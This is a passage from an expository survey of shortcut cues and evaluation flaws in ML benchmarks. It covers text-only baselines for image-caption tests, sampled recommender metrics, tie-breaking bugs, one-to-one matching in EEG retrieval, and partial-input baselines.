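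Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, looked for such cues in 17 benchmarks. One of their baselines was LLaMA 2, a language model from Meta, which gives a caption $C$ with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$ the log-likelihood

$$L(C) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(c_i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

No term can be positive, so each additional token tends to lower the total. If each word in the teddy bear captions contributed −3, the true caption would score −24 and the longer one −33. Dividing each total by its number of tokens would give both captions −3.

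Udandarao and colleagues ran both versions. They also trained a network to write captions for images, fine-tuned it on COCO, and then gave it only the two captions. It chose by likelihood per token. These are the scores on SugarCrepe, with the small CLIP model that they used for comparison:

| Alteration | CLIP | LLaMA 2, total | LLaMA 2, per token | Captioner, no image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
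| Added object | 77.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% | 97.8% |
| Added attribute | 68.2% | 93.6% | 51.6% | 99.3% |
| Replaced object | 90.9% | 46.3% | 43.2% | 71.6% |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0% | 59.0% | 55.3% | 74.0% |
| Replaced relation | 69.2% | 67.4% | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Swapped objects | 61.4% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 74.4% |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 78.4% |
| Average | 72.9% | 70.9% | 52.5% | 82.4% |

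Length explains why LLaMA 2 does so well on added words when it uses the total score, but not why the captioner, which divides its score by length, still gets nearly every added-word case right. The reason may be that ChatGPT was instructed to supply an attribute that was "plausible but uncommon". A model that knows how COCO captions usually read can spot the uncommon word.

People wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote most of the false ones. Fine-tuning on COCO raised the captioner's score on replaced objects from 58.5% to 71.6%, which suggests that the style of human-written captions is a cue. Udandarao and colleagues don't say whether the fine-tuning data included any of the test captions, so some of this gain could come from memorisation. Without fine-tuning, the captioner still averaged 79.0%.

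A larger CLIP model would narrow the gap. The best of the 17 CLIP models that Hsieh and colleagues tested averages 81.9% over the same seven types, about the same as the captioner. It scores 96.7% on replaced objects, where no text-only model scores nearly as high, so that part of SugarCrepe measures something about the image. The parts with added or swapped words are much weaker evidence that a model uses the image.

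The filter removed little beyond what its own models could detect. When Udandarao and colleagues tested models on the filtered captions, the grammar model that had served as a filter scored 52.7%. The same small network trained for two other language tasks scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and the language model Flan-T5 scored 79.5%.

### A text-only score below chance

*Whispers from the Neighbors* seems to contradict this. It reports that GPT-2 scores 44.4% on SugarCrepe, which is below chance, and treats SugarCrepe as the only one of its benchmarks that can still test whether a model uses the image.

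The difference probably comes from the scoring. GPT-2's 44.4% is an average over all cases, and more than a quarter of the cases have an added object. Weighting LLaMA 2's results by the number of cases of each type gives 44.9% with per-token scores but 71.3% with total scores. GPT-2's result is very close to the per-token figure, so the paper probably divided by length.

If so, the low average hides cues that point in opposite directions. LLaMA 2's per-token score on added objects is 16.3%, so picking the caption with the lower likelihood would be right 83.7% of the time. On swapped attributes, picking the one with the higher likelihood is right 71.5% of the time. A model that learned to treat the two types differently could do well on both, so text-only results should be broken down by type of alteration.

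In the same paper, CLIP-type models picked the true candidate 61% to 67% of the time when they compared the two candidates with captions of an unrelated image. This is another sign of a cue, since those captions are in the style of COCO but contain no information about the right image.

### Later filters

Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, still use filtering, but with more precautions. They replace a single object, attribute or relation, which leaves the length nearly unchanged, and keep a replacement only if two language models give it about the same likelihood as the original. Even then, GPT-2 ranked the true caption higher in up to 75% of the pairs for some types.

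They therefore discarded questions until GPT-2, Vera and a grammar model all scored close to 50%. Between 27% and 45% of the questions remained, depending on the types of words in the captions. They report text-only scores for just these three models. Given what happened to SugarCrepe, a test with models not used for the filtering would be more convincing.

SugarCrepe++ (2024), a successor to SugarCrepe, adds a second true caption with different wording. A model must rank both true captions above the false one, as *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) explains. This penalises models that depend on exact wording, but a text-only model can still succeed if both true captions sound more natural than the false one.

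### Two captions for two images

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) removes the advantage of text-only models without identifying the cues they use. It pairs two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. In one case, the first caption describes a tree inside a shopping cart, and the second describes a cart inside a tree. Each caption matches only one of the two images.

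Write $s(C, I)$ for a model's score for caption $C$ with image $I$, and let $C_0$ belong to $I_0$ and $C_1$ to $I_1$. The model earns the text score for a case only if it picks the right caption for both images:

$$s(C_0, I_0) > s(C_1, I_0) \quad \text{and} \quad s(C_1, I_1) > s(C_0, I_1)$$

A text-only ranker gives a caption the same score $t(C)$ whatever the image. To match both images to their captions, it would need $t(C_0) > t(C_1)$ and $t(C_1) > t(C_0)$, which is impossible, so its text score is 0%. If each image counted separately, the ranker would be right for one of the two images and score exactly 50%.

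The proof covers every property of the captions, including grammar, plausibility, length, authorship and any that nobody has thought of. It also holds if the captions contain different words. Matching the words is meant to stop a model from succeeding by recognising the objects alone.

Winoground also has an image score, for matching each of the two captions to the right image, and a group score, for getting all four comparisons right. A model that scores the pairings at random passes the text test 25% of the time, and the image test equally often. It passes the group test only when the two right pairings get the two highest of the four scores, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders, or 16.7% of the time.

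People reached a group score of 85.5%, while the best model that Thrush and colleagues tested reached 14.5%. A result below chance doesn't have to mean that a model has no relevant information. Suppose a model adds one point for a right pairing but gives $C_0$ three extra points with any image:

| | Image $I_0$ | Image $I_1$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caption $C_0$ | 4 | 3 |
| Caption $C_1$ | 0 | 1 |

The model gives the right image the higher score for each caption, so it passes the image test. But it picks the wrong caption for $I_1$, so it fails the text and group tests. A preference for one caption can therefore hide real ability in this design, whereas in ARO it could create the appearance of ability.

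### What the pairing costs

The main drawback is the labour involved. Four experts wrote Winoground's captions and searched a commercial photo library for matching images. This produced 400 cases, compared with more than 50,000 in ARO. With so few cases, a score of 14.5% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so it isn't clearly below the chance level of 16.7%.

Many Winoground cases also require abilities other than composition. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) labelled all 400 cases. Some depend on tiny or blurred details, and one requires reading the French words for hot and cold. Only 171 had no such complication. CLIP, which did poorly overall, did no better on these, so the extra difficulties don't explain its failure.

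Generating images takes less work than searching for them, but it can reintroduce a shortcut cue. The benchmark BiVLC pairs each altered caption with a generated image. If a person wrote the true caption and its image is a photograph, a model could match human text with photographs and machine text with generated images, and get every case right without understanding either scene. The proof for Winoground rules out cues in the captions alone or the images alone, but not a cue that both share.

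In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) report group scores of 47% to 60% on BiVLC for 14 CLIP-type models, none of which exceeds 15.2% on Winoground. They attribute the difference to benchmarks in which the two images show entirely different scenes. But most of Winoground's image pairs also show entirely different scenes, so that can't be the whole explanation. BiVLC may contain a shared cue, or its scores may be higher because many of its captions mention different objects, which are easier to recognise than a change in word order.

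Their own benchmark generates a scene and then edits a single detail, which changes only 8% of the pixels on average. One of the two researchers reviewed every image pair, and they discarded 22.4% of the attempts. The final benchmark has 1,776 cases from 80 scenes. The best of 22 CLIP-type models has a group score of 13.9%.

Delisle and Perona conclude that recent progress on composition is largely an artefact of benchmark design, though their results by type of edit are more mixed. When an edit changed the colour of one object, the models' group scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4%. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 models scored 5.8% or less. These models can often detect a new colour but rarely match it to the right object. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which processes the images and captions together, reached 42.5% on a sample of 200 cases but required a separate request for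 every comparison.

The older benchmarks are still in use. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) evaluates a new training method on ARO, SugarCrepe, VL-CheckList and VALSE. On VALSE, which tests counting, plurals and similar skills, Udandarao and colleagues found that LLaMA 2 scored 65.4% without the images and CLIP scored 64.0% with them. *Whispers from the Neighbors* recommends reporting text-only scores alongside such results. Computing these scores requires only the captions and a language model.

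## Sampled candidates, ties and one-to-one matching

The wording of an altered caption can reveal that it is wrong. Scores can also rise when all candidates are unaltered, depending on the number of candidates, how the evaluation breaks ties, and whether a method may use each candidate only once.

### Ranking against a few random items

Recommender systems suggest films, products or songs from catalogues that can contain millions of items. Researchers often test these systems by hiding one item that a user chose and checking how high the system ranks it. Ranking the whole catalogue for every user takes a lot of computation, so many researchers rank the hidden item against about a hundred random ones.

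Krichene and Rendle (2020), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, worked out how this changes the score. Suppose the right item ranks $r$-th among all $n$ items. Of the $n-1$ wrong items, $r-1$ rank above it, so a random wrong item beats it with probability $(r-1)/(n-1)$. Over $m$ independent draws, the number of items that beat it follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a biased coin. The rank in the sample is therefore

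$$\tilde r = 1 + B, \qquad B \sim \text{Binomial}\left(m, \frac{r-1}{n-1}\right)$$

The right item comes first if none of the draws beats it, which has probability $\left(1 - \frac{r-1}{n-1}\right)^m$.

If a query's correct item ranks 100th among 10,000, the query adds nothing to R@1 or R@10 on the full catalogue. When that item is ranked against only 100 randomly drawn items, each draw has a probability of 99/9,999, or 1 in 101, of ranking above it. The correct item therefore comes first with probability $(100/101)^{100}$, about 37%, and is almost certain to be in the top ten.

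If sampling raised all scores equally, comparisons between models would survive. Krichene and Rendle show that they don't, with an example in which each model ranks the right item for five queries. These are two of their models, with sampled scores averaged over 1,000 repetitions with 99 random items:

| Model | Ranks among 10,000 | MRR, all items | MRR, sampled | R@10, all items | R@10, sampled |
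|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steady | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0% | 100% |
| Uneven | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 20% | 56.7% |

The uneven model is better at ranking the right item near the top, but the steady model gets higher sampled scores. The sample has so few random items that a right item ranked 2nd or 100th among all candidates lands at or near the top of the sample. One ranked in the thousands still lands far down, so the sampled score depends mostly on how well a model avoids very bad ranks.

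Repeating the test doesn't help, because the order is wrong even on average. Adding more random items does help, but in this example R@10 becomes reliable only at about 5,000, half the catalogue. *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) proves that with a single random item, any sensible measure orders the models by AUC, the share of wrong items that rank below the right one. AUC is the one common measure that sampling leaves unchanged on average. The reversal also happened with real recommenders on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, where the sampled scores put the worst recommender first.

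### Corrections and their limits

The simplest correction proposed by Krichene and Rendle scales the sampled rank back up to the catalogue before computing the score:

$$\hat r = 1 + \frac{(n-1)(\tilde r - 1)}{m}$$

With 100 random items from a catalogue of 10,000, sampled ranks of 1, 2 and 3 become estimated full-catalogue ranks of 1, about 101 and about 201. Only a sampled rank of 1 now counts as a success, so the expected R@10 for the item in 100th place falls from almost 100% to 37%, although the true value is zero. No formula can recover the missing detail from one query, because a sample this small rarely separates 1st place from 20th.

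A second correction assigns each possible sampled rank a value, chosen to keep the average error small without making the result too variable. According to the dissertation *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024), it is the only competitive estimator of those Krichene and Rendle proposed. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) argues that it ignores how the number of users affects the variance, and derives another estimator. The corrections do help. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) notes that on MovieLens they kept three recommenders in a consistent order with fewer random items than the uncorrected scores needed. Krichene and Rendle still advise against sampling where it can be avoided.

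The size of the candidate pool can distort comparisons even when candidates are not sampled. Knowledge graphs are databases that store facts as links between entities, and entity alignment matches the entities of one graph to those of another. In *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020) point out that the usual test takes its candidates only from the test pairs. Moving pairs from test to training therefore shrinks the pool, and R@1 rises even if the model stays the same. They recommend comparing the average rank with the average expected from random scores. In their experiment, the result of this comparison hardly changed with the size of the test set.

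### Random candidates in tests of language models

Sampling remains common in 2026, partly because a language model can't take thousands of items in one prompt. *Structure-Preserving Projection for Mitigating Modality Bias in LLM-Based Sequential Recommendation* (2026) ranks the right item against 19 sampled ones, so chance R@1 is 5%. *REPREC* (2026) draws 200 wrong items, some at random and some by popularity. *When History Misleads* (2026) cites the problem and uses its sampled scores only to compare methods on identical pools. Identical pools make the comparison fairer, but sampled scores can still put two models in the wrong order.

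Random items can also introduce a shortcut cue. Jdidou (2026), in *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner*, tested models that predict a student's next activity on a learning platform from 20 candidates. In one condition the 19 wrong candidates were random. In the other, they came from the activities that the course structure made most likely. The table gives R@1 for a small language model, a baseline that counts words shared with the name of the last activity, and a baseline that picks the activity that most often followed the last one:

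| Method | ASSISTments, random | ASSISTments, plausible | Junyi, random | Junyi, plausible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.0% | 11.0% | 42.0% | 16.5% |
| Shared words | 59.4% | 6.4% | 56.8% | 17.7% |
| Most common next activity | 32.3% | 4.0% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Chance | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Among random candidates, the right activity is usually the only one on the topic the student has just practised, so matching words is enough to find it. Plausible candidates remove most of that advantage. They are unfair to the last baseline, because Jdidou took many of them from the top of that baseline's ranking, but they test whether a language model adds anything. Models of up to 7 billion parameters did no better.

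### When a constant score is perfect

A ranking also depends on how the evaluation handles equal scores. In knowledge-graph completion, a model ranks all the entities in the graph as possible answers to an incomplete fact, such as "Paris is the capital of ...". Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* that the evaluations of several models put the right answer first in the list before sorting. The sort was stable, meaning it kept equal scores in their original order, so the right answer won every tie.

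Suppose the right answer is listed first for every query and a model gives every entity the same score. Sorting then leaves the order unchanged, and the model gets an R@1 of 100% and an MRR of 1.

The real models came close to this. For one query on the benchmark FB15k-237, the model ConvKB gave 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates the same score as the right answer. On average, 125 candidates tied with the right answer for ConvKB and 197 for a similar model, CapsE, compared with 0.002 for the older ConvE. Sun and colleagues traced the ties to a step in the networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. This step set about nine-tenths of the values in ConvKB and CapsE to zero, which left many candidates with nearly identical representations.

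### Rules for breaking ties

Let $a$ be the number of candidates that score strictly higher than the right answer, and $t$ the size of its tied group, including the right answer itself. Its rank can then be anything from $a+1$ to $a+t$. If all orders within the group are equally likely, the expected recall is

$$R@K = \frac{\max(0, \min(t, K-a))}{t}$$

For the group at the top, where $a$ is zero, this is the same formula as for a ranker that uses only length.

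The choice of rule matters most when everything ties. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, use the example of one right item and 30 wrong ones, all with the same score:

| Rule | Rank of the right item | R@10 | MRR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right item first | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Right item last | 31 | 0% | 0.03 |
| Middle of the tied group | 16 | 0% | 0.06 |
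| Score averaged over all orders | 1 to 31 | 32.3% | 0.13 |

Only the last rule puts a constant scorer at chance level. Sun and colleagues recommend breaking ties at random, which gives the same result on average but can vary slightly between runs. Berrendorf and colleagues prefer the middle rank of the tied group because it is reproducible. This works for average ranks but can make R@K too high or too low. If the correct candidate is among 19 tied for first, its middle rank is 10 and R@10 counts a full success, although a random order would place it in the top 10 only 10 times in 19.

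Recent papers still break ties differently. *GLIDR* (2025) breaks them at random, while *Type-Less yet Type-Aware Inductive Link Prediction with Pretrained Language Models* (2025) ranks the right answer last among tied candidates, on the grounds that random tie-breaking can overestimate performance when ties are frequent. Ranking it last gives a lower limit on performance, but it can put a model below chance merely because the model gives candidates equal scores. *Candidate-dependent residual routing trades top-of-list accuracy for recall in sequential recommendation* (2026) ranks the full catalogue and gives ties to the item with the lower catalogue number. This is harmless only if the numbering is unrelated to which items are right. If popular items have low numbers, the rule favours them in ties.

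### Scores after correcting the ties

Sun and colleagues re-evaluated the models on FB15k-237 under different rules. The scores are MRR:

| Model | Published | Right answer first | Random order | Right answer last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

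CapsE had seemed 61% better than ConvE, but with ties in random order it scores less than half as much as ConvE, which scores about 0.32 under any tie-breaking rule. KBAT's drop has a different cause. Its original code leaked test facts into training, and Sun and colleagues fixed this before running the comparison.

The same fault turned up years later in systems that recommend items to groups of people. Ma and Cheng (2026), in *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, found that several of these systems pass each score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, scores of 18 and 25 both become exactly 1. The evaluation code again stored the right item first. These are R@1 scores on the CAMRa2011 dataset, with 100 sampled wrong items:

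| Method | Original evaluation | Averaged over tied orders | Retrained without the extra sigmoid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ConsRec | 22.3% | 22.1% | not affected |
| AlignGroup | 74.0% | 10.9% | 21.5% |
| ITR | 60.6% | 14.2% | 21.3% |
| DGGVAE | 93.2% | 6.1% | 22.7% |

A fifth method, DHMAE, which ranks the whole catalogue, fell from 97.8% to 0.02%. After retraining, the methods in the table score within about 1.5 points of each other, and the older CubeRec scores 22.5%. So the apparent progress on this test came from the ties. The extra sigmoid may still have helped training in some cases, since removing it lowered ConsRec's score on another dataset.

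Guo and colleagues changed only the tie-breaking for a simple score based on product attributes. R@10 fell from 99.97% to 35.3%, barely above the 32.3% that a constant scorer would get.

Some ties come from rounding rather than from the model. Many systems compute in 16-bit formats to save time and memory, which rounds nearby scores to the same value. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that re-rank search results. It measures them with nDCG, which gives more credit when relevant results are ranked higher. Qwen3-Reranker appeared to beat gte-multilingual-reranker by 75.0 to 74.5, but it lost by 68.4 to 74.2 when the scores were averaged over the possible orders of tied results. That average understates Qwen3-Reranker's performance, because rounding discarded information in the model's scores. When the researchers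 computed only the final scoring step in 32 bits, nearly all the ties disappeared and the result was 73.4 to 74.3, close to that of a full 32-bit run.

### Matching by elimination

Many benchmarks have as many candidates as queries, and each candidate is the right answer to exactly one query. A method that sees all the test queries together can use this. If one query clearly belongs to candidate A, the method can rule A out for the others.

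Suppose a model gives these scores to three brain recordings and three images, where recording 1 belongs to A, 2 to B and 3 to C. The numbers in brackets are explained below:

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recording 1 | 6 (3.99) | 2 (0.21) | 1 (0.11) |
| Recording 2 | 5 (1.22) | 4 (3.15) | 1 (0.11) |
| Recording 3 | 4 (0.36) | 2 (0.21) | 3 (2.36) |

When each recording is matched separately, image A scores highest for all three, so R@1 is 33%. Optimal assignment instead matches each recording to a different image so that the total score is as high as possible. Of the six possible assignments, the correct one has the highest total, 6 + 4 + 3 = 13, and the next best has 10, so R@1 rises to 100%. For larger tables, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all.

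Dual softmax is a softer method. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Video-Text Retrieval by Multi-Stream Corpus Alignment and Dual Softmax Loss*, introduced it as a training loss for matching videos and sentences. It multiplies each score $S_{ij}$, for query $i$ and candidate $j$, by the share of candidate $j$ that query $i$ wins in competition with the other queries:

$$D_{ij} = S_{ij} \cdot \frac{e^{\tau S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\tau S_{kj}}}$$

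The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly each image's weight is concentrated on its highest-scoring recordings. Setting $\tau = 1$ gives the numbers in brackets. Image A scores high with every recording, but 67% of its weight goes to recording 1, 24% to recording 2 and 9% to recording 3. Each recording now has its highest value at the right image.

Now suppose recording 3 is pure noise and scores 4 with every image. Matched on its own, it gets the right image one time in three. The best assignment still matches it correctly to image C, because the other recordings take A and B. Dual softmax also matches it to C.

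A noise-input control would not detect the gain from one-to-one matching, because elimination can only amplify information that some of the queries contain. If every recording is noise, the assignment is a random pairing, which gets one match right on average regardless of the number of recordings, $N$. The expected R@1 is therefore $1/N$, the chance level.

### Reported gains

Cheng and colleagues report that adding the dual softmax loss raised R@1 on the video benchmark MSR-VTT from 44.6% to 47.3% for finding videos from text, and from 45.1% to 49.1% for finding text from videos. On MSVD, R@1 for finding videos rose from 46.9% to 49.8%. Strict one-to-one elimination can't explain the MSVD gain, because each video in that benchmark has about 40 captions. The method also corrects for candidates that score high with almost every query, like image A in the example.

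The gains can be much larger with brain recordings. THINGS-EEG2 contains EEG from people looking at pictures, and its test set has 200 concepts with one image each (*Structured Visual Target Learning For Cross-Subject eeg-to-image retrieval*, 2026). In *Brain-to-Image Retrieval and Reconstruction via Multimodal EEG Alignment* (2026), the Hungarian algorithm raised R@1 among 200 images from 86.6% to 96.4%. This result appears in the paper's appendix, with a warning that it may amount to data leakage because it relies on knowing how the test set is built.

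Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Full-Context Accuracy*, applied six such methods to the fixed scores of six EEG models, testing each model on people absent from its training data. Every method improved every model. The largest gain was for HyFI, whose R@1 rose from 13.7% to 34.1% with the Hungarian algorithm.

They then matched fewer recordings at a time against the same 200 images. For another model, BLUR, the Hungarian algorithm scored 40.2% with all 200 recordings, 33.4% with 150 and 22.0% with 25, compared with 20.1% for recordings handled separately. If the gain comes from elimination, it should shrink this way, since 25 recordings can rule out at most 24 of the 199 wrong images for any one of them. Sinkhorn, a softer method that rescales the rows and columns of the table in turn, still scored about 30% with 25 recordings, so much of its gain probably comes from correcting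 for images that score high with every recording.

### When a method may use the other test queries

Using the whole test set is legitimate if the application also supplies all the queries together and guarantees the pairing. For example, someone matching a box of tapes to their transcripts knows that each transcript belongs to one tape, and ignoring this would waste information. The score then measures how well the system matches the whole set, so it shouldn't be compared with scores for queries matched one at a time.

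One-to-one matching isn't guaranteed when a device must identify what a person is looking at. The device receives one recording at a time, the person may look at the same thing twice, and most candidates will never be the answer. The test had one-to-one pairing because the researchers showed each test image and put no others in the pool. When Xiao and colleagues added images that matched no recording, the gains for BLUR shrank.

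Correcting for candidates that score high with every query requires less information than one-to-one matching. A system could use earlier recordings to estimate which candidates these are, without knowing the later recordings or assuming that each image occurs once. A benchmark can allow this correction by supplying a separate set of unlabelled queries.

A paper that matches test queries jointly needs to treat all models alike and also report the results without joint matching, because the matching can change which model looks better. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the model ATM beat UBP, 11.5% to 10.5%, when each recording was handled separately. All six joint methods put UBP ahead, 23.6% to 15.4% with the Hungarian algorithm, although neither model's scores for any recording had changed.

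## How shortcuts are diagnosed, and where each test can mislead

Researchers exposed the shortcut cues in the earlier cases with a handful of tests, which build on each other:

1. Name a feature that might give away the answer.
2. Give a model only that feature and measure its score.
3. Replace the real signal with noise but keep the feature.
4. Remove the feature but keep the signal.
5. Test the model on examples where the feature points to the wrong answer.

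A benchmark can contain a cue that a given model doesn't use. The first two steps can only show that the cue exists, so conclusions about a particular model depend on the later steps.

### Searching for possible cues

People found many of the cues so far by noticing an odd pattern, such as missing silence. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a more systematic search in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single word should reveal the answer in a test of language understanding, because context can reverse the meaning of any word. For example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a reader needs the surrounding words to understand "far from amazing". On this view, every correlation between a single feature and the label is suspect.

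Their test compares how often a label accompanies a word with how often it would do so by chance. If a word occurs $n$ times, a share $\hat p$ of them with a given label, and the chance share is $p_0$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

They applied it to SNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The three labels are equally common, so $p_0$ is 1/3. Testing about 28,000 words calls for a strict threshold, a $z$ of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then counts as suspicious if at least 57% of its occurrences share a label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. The test therefore flags "nobody", which almost always occurs with the contradiction label, but also "for" and "to", which occur with the neutral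 label only slightly more often than chance.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the bias. Suppose there are two labels, and writers discard a share $r$ of the examples that would pair a word with the unexpected label. The word then appears with the expected label $1/(2-r)$ of the time. If $r$ is one half, that is 67% whatever the size of the dataset, though the bias is easier to detect in a larger one.

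To test whether models learn these correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models a single word as the entire input. On SNLI, the 50 most suspicious words for a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the 50 least suspicious. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the team acknowledges, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) objects that these correlations don't all deserve the same suspicion. If the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" will be correlated with positive reviews. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" doesn't. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail with reviewers who dislike pizza, whereas "amazing" is likely to keep its meaning.

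Eisenstein also uses a small artificial grammar to show that single words are uncorrelated with the label only under exact balance, for example if negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Nearly every real dataset will therefore fail a test for such correlations. A feature flagged by the test is only a possible shortcut, and someone who knows the task has to decide whether changing it should change the answer. By that standard, the length of the silence in a voice recording is a shortcut cue, because adding silence to a real recording doesn't make it fake.

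### Giving a model only part of the input

A partial-input baseline leaves out part of the input that should be necessary, such as the video in video retrieval. Researchers remove it from both the training and test examples and train a new model on what is left. Unlike a cue-only baseline, this doesn't require guessing which feature of the remaining input gives away the answer.

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and, separately, Poliak and colleagues trained natural language inference classifiers on the hypothesis alone. It is impossible to tell whether one sentence contradicts another without seeing both, yet the classifiers beat chance. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0% on SNLI, twice the chance level. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses to fit a given label and tended to use the same words for contradictions. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace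 and Boyd-Graber (2019) reached 70.1% from the hypothesis alone with the language model BERT, which scored 88.3% with both sentences.

Multiple-choice tests for current language models have the same weakness. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without the question:

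| Benchmark | Chance | Options only |
|---|---:|---:|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (without the image) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro, which was meant to be a harder version of MMLU, used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten. This lowered chance accuracy but not the options-only score, possibly because the trained model can spot most of the machine-written options and is left choosing among roughly the original four.

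A baseline's score also depends on whether the model is trained for the task or only prompted. Without training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so prompting can greatly understate a cue. When the question is removed, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself, but the trained model did better. As with SugarCrepe's captions, removing the cues one baseline could exploit left many that another could use.

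### When answering without the question is a skill

Success with partial input doesn't always mean a test is bad. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options and examined the reasoning some of them wrote before answering. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions.

Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when one model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question had been. When a model tried to guess the question on ARC, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if it then answered correctly, and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Working out a missing question takes knowledge of the subject, although the models may also have seen some of the questions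 in training. The written reasoning is also only indirect evidence, since it may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

Such reasoning can help repair a question. In one example, the options for demonstrating an exothermic reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, but on the grounds that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

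*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, also considers how models reach correct answers. Models scored much higher on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on questions the toolkit flagged as having shortcuts. Counting correct guesses can therefore lead to a different conclusion about a benchmark than judging how the model made them.

### What a baseline leaves open

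A partial-input model that scores at chance doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with a modified SNLI, in which they added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The combination gave away the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | follows | neutral | contradicts |
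| C in the premise | contradicts | follows | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradicts | follows |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so a model that receives only one of the sentences can't use it to predict the label. A model that receives both sentences can get every answer right from the code words, without understanding either sentence.

The length cue in retrieval has the same form. If every candidate is correct equally often, neither the query's duration nor the candidates' durations alone help identify the correct candidate, so a baseline that received only one side would miss the cue.

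Feng and colleagues found a milder example in the real SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised BERT's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of its previous errors. Given "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera", BERT now correctly predicted contradiction, probably because people near cameras in the training data tend to smile. Feng and colleagues treat this as a shortcut, but the noun is also real evidence about the premise, so some of the gain may be legitimate.

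A successful baseline shows one way to get the answer, but a model with the full input may use another. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses a proposal by Srikanth and Rudinger to test this with altered examples. If a new premise makes a different label correct and the model's answer doesn't change, the model is probably relying on the hypothesis.

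Sometimes a baseline succeeds because the labels are arbitrary. In failure attribution, a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and must name the step that caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, have a decisive step that replaying the run can verify. In the others, the labelled step is usually the one where the agent gave up, so a rule that always names the last step often matches the label. On the verified failures alone, guessing by position does little better than chance. This problem has to be fixed in the labels, because changing the logs would not make an arbitrary label correct.

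### Noise in training, in testing or in both

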